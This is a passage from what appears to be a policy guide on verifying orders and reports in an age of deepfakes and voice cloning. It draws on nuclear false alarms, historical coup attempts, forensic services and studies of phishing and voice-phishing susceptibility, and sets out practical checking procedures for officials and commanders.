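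His three scenarios, listed in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists newsletter (2026), are a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe. All are hypothetical, but similar forgeries have already appeared. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* reports that during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields.

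*Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026), an introduction to the same issue of the Bulletin, cites Russia's 2022 "dirty bomb" allegations as evidence that such scenarios are realistic. Inspectors could check those allegations on the ground, but their first findings came 11 days later, far too late for a decision about a missile launch.

The use of physically different sensors is the best argument against the most alarming version of Lin's thesis. A fake video can't trigger a satellite's infrared detector or produce a radar return. To fake a missile launch convincingly, an attacker would have to deceive both the satellite and the radar, with matching times and flight paths.

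A 1995 false alarm shows the value and limits of this protection. Russian radars picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket whose speed and altitude resembled those of an American Trident submarine missile. Russian satellites watching US land-based missile fields showed no launches, which Forden and colleagues think helped persuade Russian leaders that no large attack was under way. But the satellites could not reliably cover the oceans, where other Tridents might have been. Russian leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

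Sensors also don't help if false data enters the systems that process their readings. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the satellites and radars worked, but a test program and a faulty chip caused errors in the computers and communications equipment that handled the data. An intruder in those systems could cause similar errors deliberately. Sending sensor data directly to several command posts guards against this, as long as the intruder can't alter those feeds too.

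The more serious danger is that false content changes what leaders expect. Suppose forged speeches and troop movements convince a president that the chance of an attack is 50% rather than 10%. An alarm that is 20 times more likely during a real attack than otherwise would then raise the probability to 95% instead of 69%, even though the sensors worked the same way in both cases. Radars can't show what a rival government intends, so Lin's argument applies most strongly to intentions and least to missiles in flight. Before they act on an alarm, leaders should ask how much of their suspicion comes from material whose origin nobody has traced.

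### Forensic help with a suspect recording

Sometimes the only evidence is a recording. The human rights organisation WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, through which journalists and fact-checkers can send a suspect file to specialists in media forensics and AI-generated media, according to WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*. The specialists analyse the file and report what they find.

The service began in March 2023. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that about 40 academic and commercial experts examined dozens of suspicious clips during the pilot. Shirin Anlen, who managed the project, told GIJN that fake audio seemed both the easiest to make and the hardest to detect. According to WITNESS, the service worked on cases from India, Mexico, Ghana, Sudan, Ukraine, Venezuela and Georgia in its first two years. WITNESS also describes cases where detection tools failed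 or gave unreliable results. *Five things 2025 taught us about AI deception and detection* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) reports that by late 2025, detection tools were falling behind realistic longer videos.

WITNESS describes the analysis as "timely" but does not promise an answer by a set time. An official should probably allow several hours for a clear case and days for a disputed one, though these are estimates. That is too slow for checking an order that someone wants carried out at once, but it may be fast enough for a recording that could force a minister to resign next week. The service is for journalists and fact-checkers, so a government that wants similar help needs to arrange it with laboratories before a crisis. It should send them the original file if it can, since copies sent through messaging apps lose detail.

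Forensic experts examine only the recording, so they may find that a video of a burning depot is genuine even though it shows a different depot three years earlier. Their opinions can also lack independence. If three laboratories run detectors trained on the same collection of fakes, a new kind of fake may fool all three, so the official should ask what methods each laboratory used.

### How apparently independent sources fail together

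Two institutions can share a supplier without knowing it. For example, two provincial flood offices may buy their river readings from the same company, so one broken gauge will give both offices wrong data. The official can look for such links by asking what single fault would make both sources wrong. If someone quickly thinks of one, it is worth calling a third source that the fault would not affect.

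Institutions also repeat one another's reports. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US intelligence circulated about a hundred reports from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, about mobile biological weapons laboratories. German officers had questioned him and passed on what he told them. He later admitted that he had made the story up. The AP's mistaken report about Przewodów likewise had only one origin, however many outlets repeated it. Governments that share intelligence can receive their own report back from an ally and mistake it for confirmation.

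Political control makes a confirmation less informative. Suppose the president's allies run the election office, and it would announce his victory 95% of the time if he had won and 90% of the time if he had lost. If officials had put his chance of having won at 10%, the announcement should raise it to only 10.5%. An announcement from the same office that he had lost would be much stronger evidence, because its leaders would have wanted to hide a loss. Officials should therefore try to include a source that would prefer the opposite answer, such as a city that the opposition governs. In a coup, even institutions that used to be neutral may choose sides.

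An explosion can keep a hospital's staff too busy to answer the phone, so people who take silence for a denial are mistaken. If an unanswered call is twice as likely after an explosion, silence raises the probability that one happened from 10% to 18%. A spokesman who replies, "We have no information", may mean only that nobody has looked.

An independent source's silence counts against a report only if the source was working, was looking in the right place and had enough time to notice. These conditions seem to have held on 3 October 1979, when a radar on the US west coast indicated that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), a memorandum written that day, Brzezinski's military assistant, Odom, described hearing NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. No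 second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing without an impact, so the duty officer did not bring in more senior officials. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

### Which attackers independent sources stop

An attacker who can only forge content usually can't make several institutions observe something that did not happen. But he can try to deceive them before an official calls to check. He could use cloned voices to place 200 emergency calls about an explosion, and the fire service might honestly confirm that it was receiving many reports. The official should therefore ask whether a crew has seen signs of an explosion.

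An attacker who takes over an institution's real account can publish false confirmations in its name. In April 2013, hackers hijacked the AP's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. Share prices fell sharply, then recovered within minutes once the AP and the White House had denied the report. A call to the AP's newsroom would have reached staff who could check with the agency's reporters at the White House, so officials should call an institution before treating a post on its official account as confirmation.

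An attacker who controls the national network can block or alter answers from every institution that uses it. Officials should therefore include at least one source that doesn't depend on that network, such as an embassy with a satellite telephone or a foreign seismic institute that publishes its data abroad.

An attacker with human helpers needs one inside each institution the official consults. That is difficult if the official chooses from a long list and doesn't announce the choice, but much easier if every office always calls the same two places.

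If staff are on duty, each call should take seven to nine minutes, about as long as any other callback. Three colleagues who call three institutions at the same time might get their answers and trace where the information came from in 10 to 20 minutes. The institutions' telephone lines limit how many officials they can serve. If 50 offices all ring one hospital, few will get through, and the calls will interfere with ambulance work. A single duty office can make the calls and send the others the result, authenticated with a code, along with how each source knows. The 50 offices then all depend on that one office, so a few should still make their own checks.

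## Verifying who is in command during an attempted seizure of power

Callbacks, codes and hotlines all rely on an honest person at the other end who is free to answer. During a coup, that person may be dead, locked in a room or one of the plotters.

A genuine code proves less than usual during an attempted seizure of power, because a group that has captured the command post may hold it, and so may a general who has joined the plot. Plotters may not need to forge anything. The German officers who tried to overthrow Adolf Hitler on 20 July 1944 used a real emergency plan, code-named Valkyrie, which the army had issued a year earlier. The guard battalion in Berlin received the correct code word. *Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander, 2019) explains that the officers sent their orders over the army's own teleprinters.

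### Four facts to establish

A commander who receives an order during a coup needs to know whether the leader is alive, is free, holds office lawfully and is obeyed. Evidence for one of these facts often reveals little about the others.

| Fact | Useful evidence | Evidence that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | People from rival institutions have just met the leader | A recording, a letter or a voice on the telephone |
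| Free | The leader can talk without guards and leave with the visitors | A calm manner, or the absence of a duress code |
| Holds office lawfully | The text of the constitution, and separate answers from parliament, the courts and the cabinet | An announcement on state television |
| Obeyed | Commanders of separate units describe the orders they are carrying out | A claim that "the whole army" supports one side |

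Soldiers overthrew Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, in August 2023. While detained, he appeared in a video from his residence, asking friends abroad to "make noise". The video was real, but he no longer controlled the army.

A leader who is alive, free and in office can still give an unlawful order. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on live television. About two and a half hours later, the National Assembly voted 190–0 to demand that he lift it. A callback to Yoon's office would have confirmed that he had declared martial law, but not whether soldiers should enforce it.

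The Iranian officials who met Mojtaba Khamenei in 2026 could testify that he was alive, but outsiders could not tell from that who was making the decisions.

### Berlin, 20 July 1944

The plotters wanted to end Nazi rule and the war, so the check described here helped a murderous dictatorship survive. It is still worth studying because several participants wrote down what they did and when. Major Otto Ernst Remer, who commanded the guard battalion, wrote his report two days after the coup attempt. Remer and Schlee (1954), *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli*, contains that report and another by a company commander. Lieutenant Hans Hagen, who had links to the propaganda ministry, gave his account in October, published as Hagen (1955), *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli*. Times for events elsewhere come mainly from *Der 20. Juli 1944 im „Liveticker“*, a German teaching resource by Arbeitskreis für Landeskunde/Landesgeschichte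 RP Tübingen.

- 12:42 p.m.: A bomb explodes at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. It kills four people, but Hitler has only slight injuries.
- 3:50: General Friedrich Olbricht, one of the plotters, starts Valkyrie in Berlin. Just before 4:00 his superior, Friedrich Fromm, telephones headquarters and learns that Hitler is alive.
- 4:10: Remer receives a summons from the city commandant, Paul von Hase, who belongs to the plot. Hase tells him that Hitler has had an accident, that the army has taken over and that he must seal off the government district. Not even ministers may pass.
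- About 4:45: Remer returns to his barracks and briefs his officers. He has seen typed orders on Hase's desk but has received nothing in writing.
- Shortly after 5:00: Hagen tells Remer that he suspects a coup. Remer lets him go by motorcycle to ask the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels.
- 5:25: Hagen reaches Goebbels, who knows about the bomb but not about the coup. Hagen points out that a company of the battalion is driving past the house.
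- 6:30: The battalion completes the cordon.
- Soon afterwards: A lieutenant brings Remer a message to come to Goebbels. Remer asks Hase for permission, and Hase orders him to stay. He goes anyway.
- 6:55: Remer arrives. Goebbels tells him that he spoke to Hitler a few minutes ago, and has him put through. Hitler asks whether Remer recognises his voice. Remer says yes, and Hitler orders him to crush the revolt.
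- About 7:00: The call ends.

Small details made Remer suspicious. He found it odd that nobody had named a successor to Hitler, though he could not remember whether he said so at the time. At Hase's office he overheard that a different unit would now arrest Goebbels, and concluded that his superiors did not trust him. Hagen's main clue was probably wrong. He thought he had seen a retired field marshal, Walther von Brauchitsch, driving through Berlin in full uniform, but later called him only the "supposed" Brauchitsch. A mistaken clue can still justify a check, as long as officials base their decision on what the check finds.

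Remer had good reason to make himself look decisive. In a note printed with Hagen's report, Hitler's secretary, Martin Bormann, relayed trial evidence that Remer was at first inclined to carry out all the orders he received and went to Goebbels only after Hase allowed it. According to a later note in the same file, Remer's account was right on the essential points, but nobody had questioned him. The disagreement affects his reputation more than the order of events in the check.

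After the call, Remer still did not know which other units would obey Hitler. A colonel had told a nearby tank unit that it answered only to General Heinz Guderian and that anyone who disobeyed would be shot. Remer sent an officer to find out which side the unit was on, and the officer reported that it was loyal to Hitler. Remer had also agreed to telephone Goebbels every 20 minutes, so each man would have learned fairly quickly if the other had been detained.

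Fromm had correctly checked by calling back three hours before Remer spoke with Hitler, but the plotters arrested him when he refused to join them. Headquarters began telling the regional commands at about 4:00 p.m. that the attack had failed. Officers in Vienna and Paris nevertheless arrested party and SS leaders that evening. In Stuttgart, staff finished work at 6:00 p.m. as usual and did not react to the Valkyrie orders, according to the Landesbildungsserver Baden-Württemberg. At 9:05 p.m., the plotters were still claiming in messages that Hitler was dead.

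### What a cloned voice would change

Remer had met Hitler, who had given him a medal the previous year. Today, having met someone would be a poor reason to trust their voice on the telephone. An AI voice clone could sound like them, answer simple questions and give plausible orders, so the most famous part of the check would no longer work.

The visit to Goebbels would still have some value, because Remer could see whom he was talking to and Goebbels did not belong to the army command that had issued the suspect orders. But the visit could not verify that Hitler was on the telephone. Goebbels controlled the telephone in his house, so if he had wanted to seize power himself, he could have connected Remer to a clone of Hitler's voice.

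Remer could have guarded against this by calling headquarters again from a different building, using a number from his own directory. He could have asked for an officer he knew and had him walk into Hitler's room to ask a question about the medal ceremony that could not be answered from newspaper reports. He could also have called a regional command that had heard from headquarters directly. None of these steps would be certain to work if the plotters controlled the telephone network. Taylor notes that the army's signals chief, Erich Fellgiebel, had joined the plot.

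Voice cloning would help plotters in another way. The plotters against Hitler needed his death to justify their orders, and their story collapsed when he spoke. Modern plotters could leave the leader's fate vague and use a clone of his voice to approve the cordon. An officer who asked only whether the leader was alive would then get a reassuring answer from the plotters.

Hitler went on the radio at 1:00 a.m. His first stated reason was that people should hear his voice and know he was unhurt (TracesOfWar, *Hitler's radio proclamation about the assassination attempt on 20 July 1944*). Not everyone was convinced. In a newsreel made some months later, after his New Year's address, the commentator still asked whether the man on film was really Hitler and whether the voice on the radio was his (German History in Documents and Images, *Nach dem gescheiterten Attentat auf Hitler (1944)*).

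### Spain, 23 February 1981

In Spain in 1981, coup plotters claimed to act for the King, who was alive and free and contradicted them. At 6:23 p.m. Lieutenant-Colonel Antonio Tejero led armed civil guards into parliament and took the government and all 350 deputies hostage. He shouted "in the name of the King". Police at the building did not resist because they thought the raid was an anti-terrorist operation. *The 1981 coup d’état and trial in Spain* (Powell, 2019) gives the fullest account of that night.

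King Juan Carlos learned of the assault from the radio, where he was listening to the parliamentary session. His secretary general noted the time as 6:22, according to *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years* (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, 2026).

At 6:45 General Jaime Milans del Bosch declared a state of emergency in Valencia and sent tanks into the streets. He announced that he would keep order until he received instructions from the king. He seems to have believed that the king approved. His fellow plotter General Alfonso Armada, a former head of the royal household, had encouraged that belief at two meetings. Armada did see the king often, but the message he passed on was false.

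Near Madrid, another plotter told General José Juste, head of the Brunete Armoured Division, that the king supported the rising. Juste telephoned the palace and asked for Armada. Staff there told him that Armada was neither present nor expected. That contradicted the plotters' story, and Juste stood his units down. He had asked about something the staff could see for themselves. His call also alerted the king to Armada's role, and when Armada then asked to come to the palace to help, the king told him to stay at his post.

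The king spent the evening telephoning the captains general, who commanded the military regions. At 10:35 p.m. he sent them all a command to maintain constitutional order, according to Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* (2026). Rebel soldiers had occupied the television headquarters until after 9 p.m., and a television crew did not reach the palace until 11:35. The king's recorded address was broadcast at 1:15 a.m., almost seven hours after the assault. Milans del Bosch gave way only after a telex and further calls. At 4 a.m. the king told him "This must end once and for all", according to Catalan News' *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup*. The last hostages left parliament around midday.

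With the ministers captive, the king also had the senior officials of each ministry form a temporary government, so commanders could hear from a civilian authority as well as the palace. The two were not fully independent, because the officials announced that they were acting on the king's instructions.

Madrid's captain general, Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, later said that he would have assaulted parliament if the king had ordered it. If several generals were ready to obey the king whether he supported or opposed the coup, plotters with today's voice-cloning tools could have imitated him and telephoned them first. To verify the order, each general would have had to call the palace back on a known number and ask colleagues what they had heard.

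The plotters could also have seized the palace. An unsigned document in the files that Spain declassified in February 2026 lists leaving the king free as the plotters' first mistake, according to Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026). The files contain no transcripts of the king's calls to the captains general, so much of what is known about those calls comes from memory. Some historians give the king less of the credit for stopping the coup. The commander in Zaragoza reportedly wanted to support it but held back because his fellow commanders did not all agree.

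### Turkey, 15–16 July 2016

In Turkey, the plotters captured the officer who would normally have confirmed military orders, chief of the general staff Hulusi Akar. They took him hostage at 11:30 p.m., according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Timeline of Turkey's failed coup attempt*. ISW (2016) reported that he and other senior officers had refused to cooperate. The government appointed an acting chief at 6:52 the next morning, according to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs. For more than seven hours, a call to Akar's office could have reached only people with no authority to answer for him.

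Turkey's prime minister, Binali Yıldırım, said on live television at 11:05 p.m. that a group within the military was attempting a coup. At 12:13 a.m. soldiers forced a presenter at the state broadcaster, TRT, to read a statement that the military had taken power, so the broadcast was genuine but the presenter was not speaking freely. Thirteen minutes later President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke on the private channel CNN Türk through a video call on a presenter's phone, according to KSL's *How Turkey's failed coup unfolded, hour by hour*.

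That call would be much weaker evidence today, and even in 2016 it could not show where Erdoğan was. Daily Sabah's *Chronology of the fizzled coup attempt in Turkey* (2016) says he spoke from Marmaris, but the Hürriyet timeline says he had left 15 minutes earlier. He landed in Istanbul at 3:20 a.m., almost three hours after the call, and people could then see him in person.

Commanders also had evidence from within the army. At 12:20 the defence minister said the plotters were outside the chain of command. At 1:10 General Ümit Dündar, commander of the First Army in Istanbul, announced that he was working with the city's governor against the coup. Dündar could speak for his own troops, which neither the minister nor the president could do from a distance.

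The plotters understood the danger of such contacts. Daily Sabah's *Coup plotters' messages shed light on a dark night* (2016) reports that they warned one another not to return calls from superiors outside the plot, and urged the capture of Dündar. An analysis of their WhatsApp group on the European Press Prize site adds that they saw private broadcasters as a problem. Since plotters may try to prevent outside contact, an officer whose superior forbids him to call anyone else has a good reason to call someone else.

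### Gabon and the video that few people trusted

In October 2018 Ali Bongo fell ill in Saudi Arabia with what turned out to be a stroke. He spent weeks recovering in Morocco while his government released little information. At the end of the year it published a video of his New Year's address. He hardly blinked and his face looked stiff, and an opposition politician called the video a deepfake.

Early on 7 January 2019, soldiers seized the state radio station in Libreville. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said President Bongo's address had strengthened doubts about his ability to carry out his duties. Loyal forces ended the attempt within hours. Forensic specialists who later examined the video of the address did not find a deepfake, and a stroke can explain the odd movements.

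The soldiers' complaint was about Bongo's fitness, so it did not depend on the video being fake. They may also have wanted power anyway and used the address as a pretext. The deepfake rumour probably made their statement more believable, but it does not fully explain the coup attempt.

A meeting with independent witnesses would have settled part of the dispute by showing that Bongo was alive and able to converse. The government could have arranged for him to spend half an hour with an opposition member of parliament, a judge, a foreign ambassador and a doctor whom none of them had chosen. They could have asked him about that morning's news, touched his hand and spoken to him without his staff present. Morocco's king had visited him in December, but the king was his host and friend, so sceptics had little reason to accept the visit as proof.

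The same visitors might have reported that Bongo was too ill to govern. That may be why the government preferred a video, in which it could choose the camera angle and edit out his mistakes. In a case like this, refusing a meeting is weak evidence that a leader is dead and stronger evidence that his staff have something to hide about his health. Only the body that the constitution authorises to declare a president unfit could have decided, after hearing medical evidence, whether he could remain in office.

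### A fabricated coup in France

In December 2025 an AI-generated video showed a journalist reporting that an unnamed colonel had taken power in France. *France's Macron Upset With Facebook* (Abo Marq, 2025) points out that the journalist's supposed outlet, "Live 24", does not exist. A 17-year-old in Burkina Faso made the video and posted it on TikTok on 9 December. After he reposted it on Facebook, it attracted more than 12 million views, according to News Central's *Burkinabe Teen Has No Regrets Over Fake Coup Video*.

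A worried African head of state, whom President Emmanuel Macron did not name, sent Macron a direct message on Facebook to ask what was happening, according to heise online's *Fake news about coup*. Macron said he laughed at first. His officials asked Facebook to remove the video, but the company refused because the video did not break its rules. Macron then contacted the company himself, without success, LBC reported.

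The foreign leader was right to ask before reacting, but messaging Macron was a poor way to check. If a colonel really had seized power, his men might also have had Macron's phone and could have replied "All is well".

The leader's own embassy in Paris could have given a better answer within minutes. Its staff could have looked for soldiers at the presidential palace and the ministries, and called other embassies and members of parliament from different parties. A coup inside a closed palace is harder to rule out this way, so the embassy would also have had to ask for a meeting with a senior French official.

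Facebook's refusal also shows that a government targeted by a false coup report can't count on a platform to remove the report quickly. The government needs to have its leader appear in public and to send a denial to embassies and regional commanders over channels they already know.

### A commander's procedure

Suppose a brigade commander receives an authenticated order at 9 p.m. to surround parliament because the president is dead. A reasonable procedure would be:

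1. Write down the order and the claim it rests on. The commander notes who gave it, by what route, and what authority that person would have if the president really had died. A constitution normally names a successor. If the order names a "council" or simply "the army", he has found a discrepancy before making a single call.

2. Take no irreversible step. He can recall soldiers to barracks, check the radios and guard the ammunition. He should not open fire, arrest politicians, shut down broadcasters or hand over a position that he could not retake. Remer's cordon was reversible, but it still trapped people inside and helped the plotters while it lasted.

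3. Confirm through several constitutional offices. He or his staff call the president's office, the prime minister, the speaker of parliament and the highest court, on numbers already on file. They ask who now holds the office and when the person answering last saw the president. Three people making these calls at once might need 10 to 20 minutes.

4. Compare notes with peers. The commander calls other brigades and asks for the exact wording of their orders. Plotters may have told one brigade that the president is dead and another that he has approved the operation. He should ask each colleague, "Whom have you spoken to yourself?" It is wise to start with neutral questions, since a colleague may belong to the plot. Remer told his messenger not to mention a coup in front of Hase.

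5. Get people from rival institutions to see the leader. An army officer, an opposition politician and a judge could go together, with an ambassador who has his own satellite telephone. They ask a fresh question, talk to the leader without guards and suggest that he leave with them. A refusal does not prove captivity, because real bodyguards may also object, but the visitors should report it. Each then reports separately to his own institution.

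6. Share the result and set a time for the next check. Fromm's discovery that Hitler was alive did little good once the plotters had locked him up. The commander should tell several peers at once what he has learned and from whom. He should also agree on regular calls, because a leader who is free at 10 p.m. may be a captive by 11.

The visit in step 5 might take one to three hours in a capital, and far longer if the leader is abroad or roads are closed. But one visit can serve every commander who trusts at least one of the visitors. If rival institutions disagree about who holds office, more evidence about the leader's health won't settle the dispute, and the commander has to turn to the constitution and a legal adviser. Some military rules explicitly limit the duty to obey. Spain's Royal Ordinances of 1978, for example, released soldiers from obeying orders that were crimes against the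 constitution.

This procedure is meant to counter attackers who have human helpers inside the state, but it becomes less effective as they gain control of more institutions. If they control the president, the high court and the telephone exchange, the remaining honest sources may be regional governors, foreign embassies and other commanders.

### Does waiting help whoever moves first?

Plotters try to look as if they have already won. If a small group holds the television station and every commander waits for certainty, it may keep control because nobody opposes it. A captive leader may also die while officers arrange for witnesses. Requiring commanders to wait could therefore help the plotters, who have prepared in secret.

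Whether staying in barracks stops a coup depends on whether the plotters need troops they don't already control. Suppose they control two of ten brigades and need five to hold the capital. The coup fails if the other eight stay in barracks. But if two brigades are enough, the plotters can take the capital as long as the other eight don't intervene. The historical cases mostly resemble the first situation. The German plotters depended on units outside the plot, such as Remer's, and the Spanish plotters needed the Brunete division. In Turkey, the plotters mainly hoped to win over Akar and other top commanders, according to *Turkey's Failed Coup*. But all these coups failed, and successful plotters may have needed less help.

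The commander should therefore ask what each side would gain if his unit did nothing for the next hour. If he is ordered to move against parliament, a delay mostly hurts the people who sent the order. If he can see armed men attacking parliament, he doesn't need to know whether the president is alive before protecting the people inside, as long as his lawful duties already include protecting them. He should quickly check that what looks like an attack is not a real police operation. The Spanish police made the opposite mistake and took an attack for a police operation.

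A commander who waits also needs to say what he is waiting for. Milans del Bosch claimed to be awaiting the king's instructions while his tanks were on the streets of Valencia. A more honest statement would be, "My troops are in barracks. We will obey the lawful government, and we are confirming who can speak for it." If several commanders say this in public, as Dündar did more forcefully in Istanbul, the plotters no longer appear to have unanimous support. Once a commander has enough evidence, he should name the side he supports, because waiting longer only protects his own position.

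A foreign enemy could fake evidence of a coup to make an army hesitate during an invasion. Standing orders to defend the border should therefore remain in force while commanders find out who is in charge in the capital.

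## Preparing the checks and getting people to use them

A commander who wants to call the speaker of parliament at 9 p.m. needs the number on paper, a deputy to call if the speaker does not answer, and superiors who will not punish him for the delay. His office has to arrange this before a crisis. It also has to find out whether its staff will make the checks, since many people skip them when a caller sounds convincing.

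### What to prepare

The paper directory should list three numbers for everyone who can issue or confirm an important order: an office line, a second line through another telephone company, and a duty desk. Somebody has to dial the numbers regularly so that the office finds dead ones before an emergency. The directory is also useful to an impostor, so the office should number the copies and collect them from people who leave.

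Staff should receive their codes in person and sign for them. That meeting is a good time to practice an exchange and explain the duress code aloud.

Each post that can issue important orders needs two named deputies, at least one of them in another building. The office should record which orders each deputy may confirm and give each deputy a separate code. If a deputy uses the minister's code, nobody can tell afterwards who approved the order.

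The office also needs a list of orders that are never valid without a second channel. A ministry's list might include:

- paying more than a set sum, or paying into a new account;
- moving armed units or withdrawing guards;
- shutting down a network, a power supply or a broadcaster;
- handing over passwords, codes or private telephone numbers;
- removing or replacing anyone who can confirm orders;
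- skipping the check.

Without the last entry, an impostor could announce that the minister has waived the rule. For payments and sensitive data, U.S. Bank similarly advises its customers to verify any urgent request through a known contact method, even if it seems to come from a trusted executive, and never to let one person request, approve and execute a transfer. The bank's guidance allows confirmation by company email, which is a poor choice if the attacker may already be reading the executive's mail.

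Subordinates need written protection from punishment for delaying an order while they check it. The minister could sign a text such as: "An official who receives an order on this list must confirm it through a second channel before acting on it. An official who starts the check at once and logs the time is obeying the order. Nobody may punish that official for the delay, whoever gave the order." This doesn't protect an official who puts off the check. A legal adviser should read the text, because a minister's letter can't override a statute or military law.

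### A one-page plan for 50 senior staff

The renewal intervals below are judgements about what a ministry could keep up.

| Item | What the ministry keeps | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Paper directory | 60 numbered copies, two lines per person plus the duty desk | Dial every number and reprint each quarter; correct changes within a day |
| One-time codes | A list of 100 for each person, shared with the duty desk | Every six months; at once after a loss |
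| Duress code | Known by heart, never in the directory | With the code lists |
| Deputies | Two for each post that can issue a listed order | Monthly, and before any planned absence |
| List of orders | One page, beside every duty telephone | Yearly, and after any incident |
| Written protection | The minister's signed text, on the back of the list | Yearly, and in a new minister's first week |
| Joiners and leavers | Codes, directory and a practice check | On the first and last day |
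| Test orders | One per person, forged or genuine | Each quarter, on a random date |

The upkeep takes one clerk only about one working week a year, not counting drills. Dialling 100 personal numbers at two minutes each takes three hours and 20 minutes, or a little over 13 hours a year if done four times. Fifty code handovers of 15 minutes each take 12.5 hours, or 25 hours a year if done twice.

New employees should get their codes without waiting for the next round. At the organisation described in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), they made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about 25% of successful phishing attempts (deceptive messages that try to get a click or a password). They therefore fell for phishing at least three times as often as their colleagues.

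### NATO planners and a fabricated video

In a NATO exercise in late 2025, experienced officers reportedly ordered military action in a fictional region after seeing a fabricated news video, even though they had detailed, verified reports that no threat was imminent. Rauschenbach writes in *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* that the officers, who were operational war planners, were under time pressure and repeatedly ignored the reports in favour of the video. The account comes from Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection software and made the fakes for the exercise.

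Rauschenbach, who runs the company's public sector business, does not say how many planners took part and describes no comparison group, so it is unclear whether some would have attacked without the video. The planners also faced hostile AI analysis tools, which may also have misled them.

NATO's own publications add little. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *GLOW 2025* (2025) describes a September event in Portugal that included an experiment on how AI affects commanders' decisions. Three French, British and American companies took part. Eight experts supported them, so the experts may not have been the people tested. This was probably the same experiment or an earlier stage of it, but the article names no company and reports no result.

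The programme ended in Istanbul in October. Two articles about its conclusion don't mention deepfakes: NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025) and *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025) from NCIA, the alliance's communications agency. NATO Allied Command Transformation's later review of the programme, *Scaling Innovation Across the Alliance* (2026), doesn't report the finding either. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* retells the company's post, so it is not an independent source.

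The exercise mainly shows that such a mistake can happen. Rauschenbach concludes that armed forces need automated detection at every level of command. But the planners already had reports that contradicted the video, so a rule against acting on a single unconfirmed source might also have prevented the mistake. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning planners to receive only the reports, the reports and the video, or both plus the rule.

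### Do people check when a caller asks for something?

The most useful experiment for an office is in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), which studies phishing by voice, or "vishing". In it, 240 volunteers each played a company secretary and took three calls from an AI system, one of them malicious. The malicious caller posed as a partner company's chief executive, an IT specialist or someone from human resources, and tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or her social security number. All the data were fictitious.

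The volunteers came in four groups of 60, each with stronger instructions than the last:

| Instructions | Gave the information away |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 |
| Do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 |
| The same, with examples of what is sensitive | 23 of 60 |
| Stronger warnings, and news that callers had deceived the company before | 20 of 60 |

Examples seem to have helped by showing people which information was sensitive when they didn't already know. When the instructions only mentioned "sensitive" information, 17 of 20 people gave out the chief executive's number. When the instructions listed direct telephone numbers as an example, 8 of 20 did. The number who gave out passwords hardly changed, from 8 to 7, presumably because people already knew that passwords are secret. This is a good reason to name the orders on a ministry's list instead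 of telling staff to be careful with "important" ones. However, the groups were small, and the researchers ran them one after another without assigning people at random.

Of the 116 people who disclosed nothing, 48 put the caller off by saying they lacked the authority, offering to pass the call to a colleague, or asking for an email to the company's general address. The paper calls this a callback procedure, but it is weaker than a real one because the caller can send a forged email or try to deceive the colleague. People seem to look for a polite way to delay, and an office can give them a better one: "I'll ring you back through your office."

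Even after the strongest warnings, a third of the volunteers gave the information away. They were playing a role and had nothing of their own to lose, so real staff might be more careful. But staff might be less careful if they heard the cloned voice of a superior, which none of the volunteers did.

Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply, and up to 36% said so when the caller posed as a relative in distress. People may behave differently on a live call. The caller's persuasiveness was the best predictor of compliance. According to a summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, this was true whether or not listeners thought the caller was an AI, and frequent users of AI were no better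 at recognising AI voices. Training staff to spot artificial voices therefore looks less promising than training them to respond to what the caller asks for.

The closest evidence on obedience to an apparent superior is much older. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues reported an experiment in which an unknown "doctor" telephoned 22 nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Hospital rules forbade taking such an order by telephone, but 21 of the nurses set out to give the drug before an observer stopped them. In a 1977 variation with a familiar drug, where nurses could talk to colleagues, only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. The experiments differed in several ways, so access to colleagues may not explain the whole difference. Still, a written rule alone did very little to stop the nurses in 1966, and a duty officer is probably safer with someone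 to consult.

### What training changed, and for how long

Most controlled research on security drills concerns phishing emails. Clicking a link differs from obeying a false order, but the trials are large and test employees at work.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of a Californian hospital system through eight months of simulated phishing attacks in 2023. They randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Four groups each saw a different kind of training page whenever they clicked on a phishing link, and the fifth saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group, a reduction of roughly an eighth.

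One reason is that people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users completed the material. Those who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

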